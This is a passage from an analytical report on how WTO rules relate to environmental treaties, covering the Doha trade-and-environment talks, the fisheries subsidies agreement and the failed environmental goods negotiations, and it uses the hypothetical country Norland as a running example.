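In the baseline estimates, liberalizing clauses show no significant link with amendments or accessions. Morin and colleagues suggest that this is because governments and companies react more strongly to a threatened loss than to a possible gain. The link between restrictive clauses and amendments holds under all the controls in the table, and under controls for income, democracy, and American or EU membership. The link between restrictive clauses and accessions is less robust. Controlling for the number of original members shrinks it by almost three quarters and leaves it significant only at the 10% level. The paper adds most of these controls one at a time, so it does not show how much of either link would remain with all of them together.

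I would be cautious about the link between restrictive clauses and amendments too. A limit on catches counts as a restrictive clause, and such limits need regular updating as stocks change. By the paper's count, the 1946 whaling convention accounts for 70 of the roughly 510 amendments in the full sample. Treaties that regulate a changing resource may need more amendments whether or not they restrict trade. The link also appears only in the roughly one-fifth of treaties that provide a procedure for amendment. Still, in a random sample of 183 amendments, about 90% clearly or probably improved environmental governance, and only 2% weakened protection.

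The accession result is also hard to reconcile with the trade study. If outsiders join because restrictive clauses reduce their trade, those clauses should shift trade from outsiders to members, but the trade study found no such shift. The results could both be right if the losses are too small to affect national totals but large enough for a tuna fleet or a chemical company to complain about. Alternatively, ambitious governments may both write restrictive clauses and work hard to recruit new members, in which case the clauses themselves may do little to attract members.

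### Did trade bans bring countries into the Montreal Protocol?

The same uncertainty applies to the most celebrated example, the Montreal Protocol, which gained 151 parties after it took effect in 1989. The economist Scott Barrett is the best-known advocate of the view that its ban on trade with outsiders partly explains this growth. In 1997 he argued that a credible threat of trade sanctions can stop countries from free riding, in this case by enjoying a repaired ozone layer while others pay for it. As more countries join, an outsider has fewer places to buy or sell ozone-depleting chemicals, so staying out becomes more expensive. Once every country has joined, nobody has to carry out the threat. The draft of the trade study also attributes part of the growth to the ban, and says that several developing countries with young industries that used the chemicals ratified to avoid losing their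 supplies.

Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg disagreed in a 2003 article, *Why Cooperate?*, which disputes that the trade clauses made the protocol more attractive to join.

The Montreal Protocol alone can't easily show how much trade bans increase participation, because nearly every country joined. To isolate the effect of the bans, a researcher would need similar countries that faced different trade threats, but the protocol applied the same bans to every non-member. Developing countries also gained another reason to join in 1990, when the parties agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for compliance. Among the 647 treaties, those with a funding mechanism attracted about two and a half times as many later members as those without one. The threat of lost trade that Barrett describes probably led some countries to join, since importers of CFCs plainly had something to lose, but nobody has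 shown how large its effect was.

Whether the ban brings in new members would matter in a WTO case, because new members would contribute greatly to the ban's aim and so help to show that the ban is necessary. If Beron and colleagues are right, the defending government would have to rely on the ban's effect on where factories locate.

### A comparison with investment arbitration

Researchers have tried to measure a chilling effect directly in the neighbouring field of investment law. Many investment treaties let foreign companies sue governments for compensation before arbitrators, and critics say that this deters governments from regulating. Berge and Berger, in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, combined data on 855 such cases against 112 countries between 1990 and 2017, 133 of which challenged environmental measures, with records of those countries' environmental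 regulation.

Berge and Berger expected governments to hesitate while cases were pending, because the outcome is uncertain, and after losing cases, because compensation is expensive. Overall, neither kind of case reduced new environmental regulation. But governments with a high capacity to regulate did adopt less of it while cases were pending. Governments with a low capacity adopted more, which surprised Berge and Berger. They attribute the first result to well-staffed governments vetting new laws for legal risk, which slows adoption. New Zealand seems to have behaved this way over plain packaging for cigarettes. It put off its law until 2016, after Australia had defeated a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris over similar rules.

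If the pattern carries over to trade law, a chill would be strongest in rich countries with many trade lawyers. These countries also draft much of the text of environmental treaties. An average across all governments could miss the effect. The comparison with investment law is loose, though, because companies can start investment cases themselves and win money, which they cannot do at the WTO.

Investment arbitration is also much easier to study than WTO law. Berge and Berger could compare countries with many cases to countries with few, and the same country before and after a case. WTO law has applied to nearly all large trading countries for decades, so researchers have no comparison group outside it. They also can't compare a country's behavior before and after a defeat, because no WTO case has been brought over an environmental treaty's trade clauses.

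## The Committee on Trade and Environment and the stalled Doha mandate

WTO members could have agreed on how trade rules apply to environmental treaties without waiting for a lawsuit to settle the question. The Committee on Trade and Environment has been able to draft such a rule since 1995 but has not produced one.

### Ten agenda items and the Singapore report

The GATT had made a slow start on the subject. Its members set up a group on environmental measures in 1971 and first convened it in 1991, the year of the first tuna ruling. When ministers signed the WTO treaty in Marrakesh in April 1994, they also decided to create a committee open to every WTO member, with ten subjects:

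1. how trade rules relate to environmental trade measures, including those under environmental treaties
2. environmental policies that affect trade
3. environmental taxes, and product rules on matters such as packaging and labels
4. the transparency of environmental measures that affect trade
5. how WTO dispute settlement relates to the dispute procedures in environmental treaties
6. how environmental measures affect market access, especially for developing countries, and how removing trade barriers might help the environment
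7. exports of goods that the exporting country bans at home
8. intellectual property
9. services
10. relations with other international organisations and with non-governmental groups

Items 1 and 5 concern the treaties directly. The committee had to report on all ten items to the WTO's first ministerial conference, in Singapore in December 1996. Before the conference, governments suggested options from amending Article XX to non-binding guidelines, and Japan offered criteria for which treaties should benefit. The Singapore report found that existing WTO rules, including the general exceptions, already left room for trade measures under environmental treaties, and it recommended no change to the rules.

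The European Communities' *Multilateral Environmental Agreements (MEAs)* (2002) quotes the report's advice on item 5 in a footnote. If two parties to a treaty have a dispute over its trade measures, "they should consider trying to resolve it" through the treaty's own procedures. The same sentence begins by confirming their right to go to the WTO, so a government could follow the advice by considering the treaty's procedures and then filing a WTO complaint without using them.

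### What the Doha mandate left out

At Doha in November 2001, ministers agreed to negotiate on trade and the environment, mainly because the European Communities (EC) had pressed for it. Paragraph 31(i) of their declaration covers how existing WTO rules relate to specific trade obligations "set out in" environmental treaties. Paragraph 31(ii) covers information exchange with treaty secretariats and the criteria for giving them observer seats, and paragraph 31(iii) covers barriers to trade in environmental goods.

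In paragraph 31(i), ministers limited the treaty talks to how WTO rules apply among parties to the same treaty, and protected the WTO rights of every member outside it. Under paragraph 32, the outcome could not "add to or diminish" members' existing rights and obligations, or alter the balance between them. The words "add to or diminish" also appear in the WTO's dispute rules, and Marceau had relied on them there to argue that a panel cannot let an outside treaty displace the GATT.

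The first limit excluded the hardest question, which is whether a treaty's trade restrictions can be applied to countries that never joined it. When Norland turned away the container of American plastic, it was applying a Basel rule against the United States, which had never joined the convention, so nothing the Doha negotiators agreed could have helped it. The United States said in a February 2003 paper, which the WTO included in its compilation of submissions, that the mandate did not cover duties to act against non-parties. That excluded the bans on trade with non-parties in the Montreal Protocol and the Basel Convention. Canada seems to have missed this, because on the same day it offered Article 4.1 of the Montreal Protocol, which only bans imports from non-parties, as an example of an obligation that is easy to identify.

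The talks were limited to disputes between parties to the same environmental treaty, which the European Communities (EC) themselves called "highly unlikely". The EC's paper argued that treaties could still be important for interpreting WTO law in disputes with non-parties.

Argentina pointed out that even a modest rule could leave countries outside a treaty with more WTO rights than its members, if the members gave up some of their rights against each other. The United States warned that governments might hesitate to join the environmental treaties the rule was meant to protect, for fear of weakening their WTO rights.

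Paragraph 32 ruled out most of the remaining solutions. Switzerland, whose papers are also in the WTO compilation, considered three options. It rejected leaving the matter to judges because ministers had agreed to negotiate, and it rejected amending Article XX because that would change members' rights. It favoured an interpretative decision, which would declare that under the existing rules a trade measure required by a treaty is presumed to be necessary. A country that banned a chemical under a treaty would then no longer have to prove its case under the health exception. Instead, the complainant would have to show that the country had applied the ban unfairly.

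Switzerland maintained that such a decision would only clarify the rules. That is hard to accept, because the result of a close case often depends on who carries the burden of proof, and moving the burden would weaken the complainant's position. If the decision left the burden where it was, the treaties would gain little. Any outcome that satisfied paragraph 32 was therefore likely to be either trivial or open to the objection that it broke that paragraph.

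Japan also wanted a binding interpretation under Article IX:2 of the WTO's founding agreement. Three quarters of the members can adopt one by vote, but in practice members decide by consensus, which any member present can block.

### The quarrel over "specific trade obligations"

The negotiators spent much of their time on what paragraph 31(i) covered. The European Communities sorted treaty measures into four groups:

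- measures that the treaty spells out and requires, such as CITES permits
- measures that the treaty lists as possible ways to reach a required result
- measures that a country picks for itself to reach a required result
- stricter measures that the treaty merely allows

The EC left open exactly which measures count as specific trade obligations. India's *Relationship Between Specific Trade Obligations Set Out in MEAs and WTO Rules* (2003) used a similar list and accepted only measures that are "mandatory and specific in their entirety". The United States counted only provisions that require a party to take, or refrain from, a particular action. Korea based its narrow reading on the definitions of "specific", "trade" and "obligation" in Webster's dictionary.

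Switzerland wanted a much broader definition of a specific trade obligation, one that included measures a country needs to meet a treaty's goal, if the treaty names the policy areas in which countries should act. Its example was a ban on industrial filters that fail national standards for retaining greenhouse gases. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol did not mention filters, but it obliged rich countries to cut emissions and listed standards among the policies they could use. Canada found nothing in the protocol that could count as a specific trade obligation.

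Article 16 of the Cartagena Protocol shows why the definition mattered. It requires parties to manage the risks of living modified organisms, and to impose measures "to the extent necessary" to prevent harm on their own territory. Suppose Norland and an exporting country have both joined the protocol, and Norland bans the exporter's modified maize seed because the crop could cross with wild relatives. Norland can argue that Article 16 obliged it to act. The exporter can reply that Norland could have controlled the risk with buffer zones between fields, so the ban was Norland's own choice.

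India cited Article 16 as its example of an obligation that was not specific enough, and Korea and the United States also excluded it. The WTO compilation records no government defending it, although the Swiss definition could arguably have included it. Governments that agreed on Article 16 disagreed about other provisions, as this comparison from the compilation shows.

| Provision | India | Korea | United States |
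|---|---|---|---|
| CITES Article III: permits for species threatened with extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CITES Article VIII: enforcement against illegal trade | No, it only encourages action | No, parties choose the means | Yes, for most of it |
| Cartagena Article 10(3): the importer approves, refuses or asks for more | No, it is a right of the importer | Yes | Yes |
| Cartagena Article 16: managing risk | No | No | No |

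India's reading of CITES Article VIII is strained, because the article says that parties "shall" take measures to enforce the convention. Its reading of Article 10(3) of the Cartagena Protocol makes more sense, since an importing country that can approve or refuse a seed is not obliged to keep it out. But the consent procedures in the Protocol and the Basel Convention consist largely of such choices. Norway proposed as a compromise that a provision should qualify if it obliged a party to choose from a short list of well-defined options.

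WTO members also disagreed about whether the words "set out in" covered decisions that treaty parties take after the treaty is in force. Taiwan wanted to include even recommendations. Korea pointed out that a strict reading would leave out all such decisions, although many treaties provide only a framework and leave the details to later decisions. The strict reading would have excluded the trade suspensions that CITES members impose on one another, such as the one against Laos, because they are based on recommendations.

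The negotiations were already limited to relations between treaty parties. The narrow definitions limited them further, mainly to measures that a treaty requires, which are the easiest to defend at the WTO.

### Fourteen treaties in a matrix

Negotiators also argued about procedure. Australia proposed three phases: identify the obligations and the WTO rules that bear on them, ask treaty secretariats and governments about their experience, and only then discuss an outcome. It wanted the second phase to address "real issues" rather than "theoretical or hypothetical scenarios". According to the WTO compilation, more than twenty members supported the plan. Switzerland objected that members could get lost in analysing the mandate and should look for solutions at the same time.

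The WTO's *Matrix on Trade Measures Pursuant to Selected Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2003) covers fourteen treaties, from a 1951 convention on plant pests to the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals. It records their trade measures, their help for poorer members and any disputes to date. The WTO secretariat prepared it with the treaties' secretariats and attached a disclaimer that it did not affect any member's rights. The matrix does not classify measures as specific trade obligations, so all governments could use it without conceding anything.

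Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, suggested examining the treaties one at a time, starting with those in force longest. Norway, citing Peru, replied that this would only collect each government's own interpretation. Hong Kong also used the matrix to show that in early 2003 only 3 WTO members were outside the Montreal Protocol on ozone and 10 were outside CITES, but 22 were outside the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. The excluded question of non-parties was therefore small for the Montreal Protocol and larger for the Basel Convention.

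### The observer seats

Paragraph 31(ii) looked easier because it covered only how treaty secretariats and WTO committees should share information. WTO (2007) lists eight briefings that treaty secretariats gave the trade and environment committee between September 1997 and November 2002. It shows no others up to January 2007, where the list ends, though some secretariats attended the negotiating meetings.

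Agreeing on observer seats was harder. Four treaties already had seats on the committee: CITES, the biodiversity and climate conventions, and the Atlantic tuna convention. In October 2001 the committee postponed all other requests until the General Council, the body that runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, had dealt with observers for the whole organisation. The council was deadlocked over political requests unrelated to the environment, notably the Arab League's. The Montreal Protocol's request was still pending in January 2007.

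In February 2003 the negotiators agreed to invite UNEP and seven treaty secretariats, meeting by meeting. The Basel secretariat was one of them, so it could now attend talks about its own convention, but only if WTO members kept inviting it. The arrangement shows that members could solve a practical problem when the solution set no precedent.

### How the talks faded

The Doha round was a single undertaking, which meant nothing was final until members agreed on everything. The environment talks therefore depended on bargains over farm subsidies and industrial tariffs. In June 2006 the EC circulated a draft ministerial decision on treaties. The wider round broke down in July 2008, chiefly over farm trade. In April 2011 Manuel Teehankee, the Philippine ambassador who chaired the environment talks, circulated another draft decision on paragraphs 31(i) and 31(ii), with square brackets around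 wording that members still disputed. Ministers adopted neither draft.

At Nairobi in December 2015, ministers recorded that many members reaffirmed the Doha mandates and others did not. No later conference has repealed paragraph 31(i) or revived the talks, so the mandate formally remains, but nobody appears to be negotiating under it. A revival looks unlikely. Ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 could not finalise even a mandate for reforming the WTO, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *How GTP and TESSD helped make sense of WTO's MC14* (2026).

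### What members do instead

The committee still meets, mostly to exchange information. In February 2026 it heard a briefing from the UN climate secretariat and agreed on a trial, starting in June, in which members would voluntarily share details of their climate-related trade measures. EIN Presswire's *WTO members consider enhanced transparency on trade and climate measures*, a WTO news item, reports that Japan offered a template for sharing these details. Japan stressed that using it would neither add to nor detract from anyone's rights and obligations, which is almost the wording of paragraph 32. At the same meeting China raised concerns about the growing number of carbon standards. The June meeting opened a week of sixteen public sessions on subjects such as biodiversity and plastic pollution, according to EIN Presswire's *Members share experiences and perspectives during WTO Trade and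 Environment Week*.

In November 2020 a group of members began separate voluntary talks, the Trade and Environmental Sustainability Structured Discussions (TESSD), which Canada and Costa Rica lead. By January 2026 the talks had 79 of the WTO's 166 members as sponsors and had covered nearly 60 topics in more than 25 rounds of meetings, according to EIN Presswire's *Participants put final touches to MC14 environmental sustainability package*. Because only willing members take part, those that stay out cannot block the talks, but the results do not bind them.

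The latest TESSD output is a package for the Yaoundé conference, with a communiqué, a guide for policymakers and papers from four working groups. The groups cover climate measures, environmental goods and services, the circular economy (reuse and recycling) and subsidies. None focuses on the relationship between WTO rules and environmental treaties. An Australian delegate described the package as information that countries can use "in whichever way they think is appropriate".

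Other voluntary groups work in much the same way. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reports that a coalition of trade ministers from 63 countries, formed in 2023, adopted a "menu of voluntary actions" on climate at Yaoundé. Members of a dialogue on plastics met on 27 November 2026 to discuss alternatives to plastic, trade statistics and customs codes, according to the WTO's *Plastics Dialogue concludes first round of technical discussions after MC14* (2026). Better customs codes could help an officer in Norland tell clean plastic from Basel waste, which may be more useful in practice than a declaration that the two treaties support each other.

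### Did the deadlock matter?

On one reading, the failure left environmental treaties open to challenge at the WTO. A government that enforces a treaty's trade ban still has to defend it under Article XX, and critics say this deters treaty-makers. Switzerland warned in 2002 that without a decision by members, the question would pass to the judges. Because the Appellate Body is no longer functioning, most members can't count on a final answer from judges either.

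The opposite reading is that members saw no problem that needed a new rule. The United States took this view in 2003, saying that the relationship between WTO rules and environmental treaties "has worked and is working quite well" and that the rules had not had a "stifling effect" on treaty negotiators. As a large exporter outside the Basel Convention and the Cartagena Protocol, the United States had its own reasons to prefer the status quo. But Japan, which wanted a binding interpretation, also conceded that there had been few disputes between treaty parties.

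The committee's records are not enough to choose between these readings. The committee works by consensus, so its minutes would record no decision whether one member was determined to object or a hundred were indifferent. Members also took some of the important steps in informal consultations, including agreeing to focus on examples of obligations. The sixteen papers in the WTO compilation came from thirteen members and one observer, Saudi Arabia, and none came from an African government. Several of the papers are explicitly tentative. Canada, for example, submitted its paper "without prejudice", so the paper did not commit it to anything. The environment talks were also tied to the rest of the Doha round, so they could have failed even if every member had liked the text.

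In the papers, India, Korea and Argentina argued for narrow definitions, and Argentina objected that a broad outcome would diminish members' rights. This suggests that they saw some value in the right to challenge treaty measures. However, they gave up little by defending that right, and none of them was saying it would bring a case.

The view that no rule was needed between parties to the same treaty seems broadly correct, because even the EC expected almost no disputes between them. Trade bans against non-parties remained open to challenge, but they would have been just as open even if the negotiations had fully succeeded, because the mandate protected non-parties' rights from the start.

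## WTO negotiations on fisheries subsidies and environmental goods

The Doha negotiators never agreed on a rule for environmental treaties. But the ministers who launched those talks in 2001 also opened two other environmental negotiations, one on subsidies to fishing fleets and one on tariffs on environmental goods such as water filters and wind turbines. These two negotiations are the best evidence on whether WTO members can write environmental rules themselves.

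After 21 years, the fisheries talks produced a binding agreement. It doesn't cover the subsidies that do most to enlarge fleets, and it will lapse in 2029 unless members add rules on those subsidies or decide to keep it anyway. The WTO talks on environmental goods failed, and four small economies later signed their own agreement.

### Twenty-one years to a partial agreement

When a government pays part of a trawler's fuel bill, some trips that would otherwise lose money become profitable, so the boat keeps fishing after the catch has declined. Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026) cites a 2019 estimate that governments give their fishing industries about $35 billion a year, of which more than $22 billion is harmful. China, the EU, the United States, South Korea and Japan provide over 58% of the harmful part. A country that cuts its subsidies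 alone leaves more fish for its subsidised rivals, so countries have good reason to negotiate cuts together. The WTO already had rules on subsidies, but they protect competing producers rather than fish stocks.

In 2001 ministers asked negotiators only to clarify and improve those rules. In 2005 they called for a ban on some subsidies that contribute to overfishing and overcapacity (fleets able to catch more than fish stocks can sustain). In 2007 the chair circulated a draft that would have banned a long list of subsidies, but the talks then stalled along with the rest of the Doha round.

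In 2015 the UN General Assembly set a 2020 deadline for the talks. Target 14.6 of its Sustainable Development Goals asked governments to prohibit subsidies that contribute to overcapacity and overfishing, and to eliminate those that support illegal fishing, by that year. In 2017 WTO ministers resolved to adopt an agreement at their next conference, but they missed the UN deadline, and the pandemic delayed the conference until June 2022. There they adopted the parts they could agree on and postponed the rest. The Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies took effect on 15 September 2025, when Brazil, Kenya, Vietnam and Tonga deposited their acceptances and brought the total past two thirds of the membership, according to *WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies Enters into Force*, a notice from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM).

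The WTO's page *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* describes the agreement as the WTO's first to focus on the environment and as meeting the UN target. The second claim is overstated, because the target also covered subsidies that contribute to overcapacity, and members postponed the rules on those.

### What the agreement forbids, and who decides

The agreement contains three prohibitions. The table follows the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2023).

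| Forbidden subsidy | What triggers the ban | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| To a vessel or operator that has fished illegally, or without reporting or regulation | A finding by the coastal state for its own waters, by the flag state for its own vessels, or by a regional fisheries body | Developing countries' subsidies for fishing in their own waters are safe from complaints for two years |
| For fishing an overfished stock | The coastal state or a regional fisheries body recognises the stock as overfished | Subsidies that help rebuild the stock, and the same two-year exemption |
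| For fishing on the high seas where no regional body has authority | No finding needed | Disaster relief |

Suppose Norland subsidises fuel for a trawler, and Sudland's coastguard catches it fishing in Sudland's waters without a licence. Sudland must tell Norland that it has detained the ship or opened an investigation, give Norland a chance to exchange information, and report the final finding and any penalty. Norland must then stop subsidising the ship or its operator for at least as long as the penalty lasts. If the ship instead docks in Sudland and officials there suspect it fished illegally elsewhere, Norland need only give "due regard" to their report. The agreement therefore gives little help to a port state in Chile's position in the swordfish dispute.

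WTO officials don't have to count fish or inspect ships under this system. Governments were probably more willing to accept findings from coastal states and fisheries bodies than from a trade panel. The arrangement also avoids some of the trouble environmental treaties have with non-parties. If a regional tuna commission that Norland never joined lists a Norland trawler for illegal fishing, Norland arguably still has to stop the subsidy, because it accepted that consequence in the WTO agreement.

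The weakness is that the country paying the subsidy sometimes makes the finding itself. If Norland subsidises boats that fish only in its own waters, it decides whether the stock there is overfished. It must use the best scientific evidence available to it, but it won't have much if it doesn't look for any. A footnote confirms that no member has to investigate illegal fishing.

The two-year exemption for developing countries runs until September 2027. They can also get help from a voluntary fund, which had approved 43 grants totalling about $5.1 million, or roughly $119,000 each, by October 2026, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026).

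Members must report their fisheries rules, the steps they have taken to apply the agreement and the vessels they have found fishing illegally. By the first review, on 29 October 2026, only 28 had submitted anything. Eleven of their lists of illegal fishers came up for review, including China's and Switzerland's. Two years of reports would be a better test of compliance than one, but most governments that accepted the agreement had already reached the one-year deadline for describing their rules. *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025), a brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, warns that the paperwork may burden poorer members while the largest subsidisers keep their flexibility.

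A member can challenge a forbidden subsidy at the WTO through the faster procedure used for other prohibited subsidies. But the loser can still block the ruling by appealing to the empty Appellate Body, unless both sides belong to the substitute appeal arrangement. Panels also can't rule on claims that depend on a disputed sea border, which excludes some of the waters where governments most often accuse each other of illegal fishing. *An Environmental Agreement in a Trade Court*, a law journal article, calls the agreement largely unenforceable and predicts that governments will rely on diplomacy and unilateral measures.

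The agreement also does not bind every WTO member. Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) reports that 42 members, a quarter of the total, had not accepted it by November 2026. These members take almost 20% of the world's sea catch and include Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation.

### The subsidies that build fleets

The 2022 agreement does not generally restrict subsidies for fuel, new boats or operating losses, which contribute most to overcapacity. According to *Could the WTO Save the Oceans*, another law journal article, the only parts of the planned rules on these subsidies to survive were the ban on subsidies for fishing on the unregulated high seas and a soft duty to take care when subsidising ships under another country's flag.

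Negotiators came close to adding the missing rules. Einar Gunnarsson, the Icelandic ambassador who chaired the talks, thought members were within "striking distance" three times in 2024, at the Abu Dhabi ministerial conference, in July and in December. The draft would have let a government keep its subsidies if it could show that it managed the affected stocks sustainably. In July 2025 he said that he saw no path to agreement and would step down, according to Kanth (2025), in *WTO: Partial "Fish 1" enters into force*.

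The political scientist Kristen Hopewell, whose research Mongabay cites, attributes the deadlock to India, Indonesia and the United States, each for a different reason.

India says the sustainability exemption favours rich countries, which have the scientists and monitoring systems to prove that their stocks are healthy. It proposed measuring support per fisher, and estimated its own at $35 a year, compared with as much as $79,000 in some developed countries. The comparison supports India's claim that its payments mostly keep poor people in work. Support per fisher is a less useful measure for protecting fish, because many lightly subsidised boats can still exhaust a stock. India also wants developing countries to have 25 years to adjust, according to an Indian fisheries scientist in SeafoodSource's *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies*.

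Indonesia argues that the draft violates the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, because a coastal state has sovereign rights over the fish in its own zone. The 2022 agreement already has a savings clause stating that nothing in it prejudices members' rights under the law of the sea. Including the same clause in the new rules would answer only part of Indonesia's complaint, since a government could keep its right to manage its fish and still lose the right to subsidise its boats. Researchers quoted by SeafoodSource think the underlying worry is the income of small-scale fishers, who catch about 80% of Indonesia's fish by one consultant's estimate.

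The United States supported the draft under President Biden. Under President Trump, it reportedly considers the text too weak, and it now opposes preferential treatment for developing countries. It has not published detailed objections. Its position is especially hard to reconcile with India's, because a longer transition would satisfy India but make the text even less acceptable to the United States.

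Hopewell's count of three may understate the opposition. Gunnarsson's note recorded that several other members supported parts of the Indian or American position, though they disagreed about which parts mattered. When one country is already blocking a text, others with doubts can stay quiet. Critics also pointed out that the draft would do too little about subsidies for distant-water fishing, in which fleets work far from home. Xuefei Shi, a researcher quoted by SeafoodSource, expects that China could meet the likely cuts by shrinking a domestic fleet it already wants to reduce, while keeping its distant-water fleet.

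### Yaoundé and the 2029 deadline

At Yaoundé in March 2026, ministers welcomed the fisheries subsidies agreement's entry into force and decided to keep negotiating so that they could make recommendations to their next conference, according to the WTO's *MC14 concludes with adopted decisions, progress on key outstanding issues* (2026). They did not settle any of the disputed rules. The decision to continue was uncertain until Indonesia got its statement on the law of the sea circulated as an official conference document, as IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* describes. Ministers achieved less on digital trade, where they failed to extend a moratorium on customs duties.

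Leslie Ramsammy, Guyana's ambassador and the new chair, spent the rest of 2026 preparing for negotiations rather than holding them. In July, Indonesia presented its legal argument to the other members at a special session. Ramsammy then planned three "Fish Weeks" for brainstorming, the second of which took place on 2–6 November. He is understood to have predicted that distant-water fishing would take up much of the talks in 2027. EconoTimes' *WTO Chief Urges 2027 Push to Turn Trade Talks Into Results* (2026) reports that on 30 November the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told members that no negotiating area had yet returned to substantive talks.

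The next conference is likely to be in 2028. Under Article 12 of the fisheries agreement, members have until 15 September 2029, four years after it entered into force, to adopt "comprehensive disciplines". If they miss that deadline, the agreement and its existing prohibitions terminate immediately unless the General Council decides otherwise. Because the council works by consensus, a single member could block both the fuller rules and a decision to keep the current ones.

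Drafters presumably wanted the clause to stop members from treating the partial agreement as final. But it puts pressure only on governments that value the existing rules. India accepted those rules in the summer of 2026 and would lose something if they lapsed, while Indonesia is not bound by them and would lose nothing directly. Extending the agreement would keep it from lapsing but would also remove the pressure. Third World Network, a developing-country campaign group, reported that several members already suspected the director-general of wanting to drop the four-year requirement.

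### Environmental goods: a list nobody could agree on

Paragraph 31(iii) of the Doha declaration called for the "reduction or, as appropriate, elimination" of tariff and non-tariff barriers to environmental goods and services. Lower tariffs on solar panels or sewage pumps would make pollution control cheaper and increase exporters' sales. These cuts required no exception from the GATT, because reducing tariffs is a central purpose of the WTO.

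Ministers did not define an environmental good, and some products were hard to classify. A pipe can carry clean water or crude oil, and customs codes rarely distinguish between these uses. A gas turbine is cleaner than a coal plant but still burns fossil fuel. Rich exporting countries proposed a list of 153 products. India wanted to cut tariffs only on goods bought for approved environmental projects, so a pump would qualify at a water treatment plant but not at a refinery. Most governments preferred definitions that covered their own exports. Brazil, for example, wanted to include ethanol, which it exported and the United States taxed.

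A smaller group made more progress outside the WTO. In 2012 the 21 members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum that includes China, Japan, Russia and the United States, endorsed a list of 54 product categories and promised to cut tariffs on them to 5% or less by the end of 2015. The list included solar panels, wind turbines and bamboo flooring. The promise was voluntary, so a member could raise a tariff again without breaking a treaty. Some members' tariffs on these products were also already low.

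In July 2014, 14 WTO members, including China, the EU and the United States, began negotiating a binding Environmental Goods Agreement, starting from the APEC list. The group grew to 18 participants, which represented 46 WTO members because the EU negotiated for its member states. The negotiation was plurilateral, meaning that only willing members took part. They intended to abolish tariffs on about 300 products and, as the most-favoured-nation rule requires, extend the cuts to every WTO member. Outsiders would therefore get the lower tariffs without giving anything in return. Participants could tolerate this only if the largest exporters joined, so China's agreement was essential.

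Ministers met in Geneva in December 2016 to finish the Environmental Goods Agreement and failed. The best-known dispute was over bicycles. China wanted them on the list of covered goods, and the EU, whose bicycle makers feared Chinese competition, did not. The EU already charged anti-dumping duties of up to 48.5% on Chinese bicycles, on top of an ordinary tariff of around 14%. A bicycle helps the environment if its owner would otherwise have driven, but customs officers cannot check that. European officials complained that China had produced a new list at the last moment, and Chinese officials rejected the blame. Donald Trump had won the American presidential election a month earlier, and the negotiations never resumed.

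In 2019, five small economies (Costa Rica, Fiji, Iceland, New Zealand and Norway) took up the idea and began negotiating an Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability, and Switzerland joined them. Costa Rica, Iceland, New Zealand and Switzerland signed it on 15 November 2024, without Fiji and Norway. It abolishes tariffs on more than 300 environmental goods, opens trade in related services, restricts some fossil fuel subsidies and sets guidelines for voluntary eco-labels. It did not take effect on signing because each government still had to ratify it. Other WTO members can apply to join later.

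The tariff cuts apply to goods from all WTO members, so outsiders benefit without cutting their own tariffs, which was also a problem for the 2014 group. It matters less to these four small markets, which have little bicycle industry to protect. Switzerland gave up almost nothing on goods because it had already abolished its industrial tariffs in January 2024. The agreement shows that governments can settle on a list when they give up little by doing so, but not that China and the EU could agree on one. Larger countries can now copy its text.

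### Why the fisheries talks got further

One explanation is that a rule against subsidies limits government spending rather than imports. Norland can stop paying for its trawler's fuel without blocking anyone's fish, so no exporter loses a market and no government has to defend an import ban under Article XX. This probably made the fisheries agreement easier to reach than a rule on trade bans would have been. The same explanation can't account for the failure of the environmental goods talks, since tariff cuts don't block imports either.

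The difference in who supplied the facts is a more convincing explanation. Fisheries negotiators could let coastal states and regional bodies decide which ships had broken the rules and which stocks were overfished. No outside body had an accepted list of environmental goods, so trade negotiators had to decide whether a bicycle qualified while their own manufacturers lobbied them. An independent technical panel might have helped, but governments would still have had to agree to accept its list before seeing it.

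The UN target gave the fisheries talks a deadline and made it embarrassing for members to walk away. The environmental goods talks had no comparable target. Target 14.6 covered subsidies for overcapacity as well as for illegal fishing, but in 2022 members agreed on illegal fishing and not on overcapacity. The target may explain why they reached an agreement, but it doesn't explain why they left overcapacity out.

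The cost to the largest subsidisers better explains why the talks stopped where they did. Few governments would defend paying a ship to fish illegally, and the ban on subsidies for overfished stocks depends partly on the subsidiser's own findings. Fuel and boatbuilding subsidies are worth far more to the fleets that receive them. The fisheries rules also required consensus, which gave every member a reason to hold out for an exemption. The environmental goods talks had only 18 participants, but a deal still depended on a few large ones, and the talks broke down over much smaller sums than those at stake in the fisheries talks.

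These explanations rest on two negotiations that differed in subject, membership and timing. The environmental goods talks might have continued if the 2016 American election had gone differently, and the fisheries rules might have been completed if India had accepted the Abu Dhabi text in 2024. Neither negotiation dealt with treaty bans on imports from non-parties. Under the consensus rule, WTO members could authorise such bans only if the countries whose exports they would stop agreed.

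## Developing countries and the charge of green protectionism

Poorer exporters would have a large say in any such decision because low-income countries make up most of the WTO's membership (Dagne, 2010, *The Debate on Environmentally Motivated Unilateral Trade Measures*). Many of their governments suspect green protectionism, the use of an environmental reason to shelter domestic producers or shift costs onto poorer exporters. They currently object most to the EU's carbon border levy, which a WTO panel has been examining since September 2026.

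### The objection

At the WTO's 2024 ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi, India's commerce secretary complained about trade restrictions that governments impose "in the guise of environmental protection", ThePrint reported. India had explained its reasoning a year earlier in a paper for the WTO's environment committee, which Kanth (2023) quotes at length in *Trade*.

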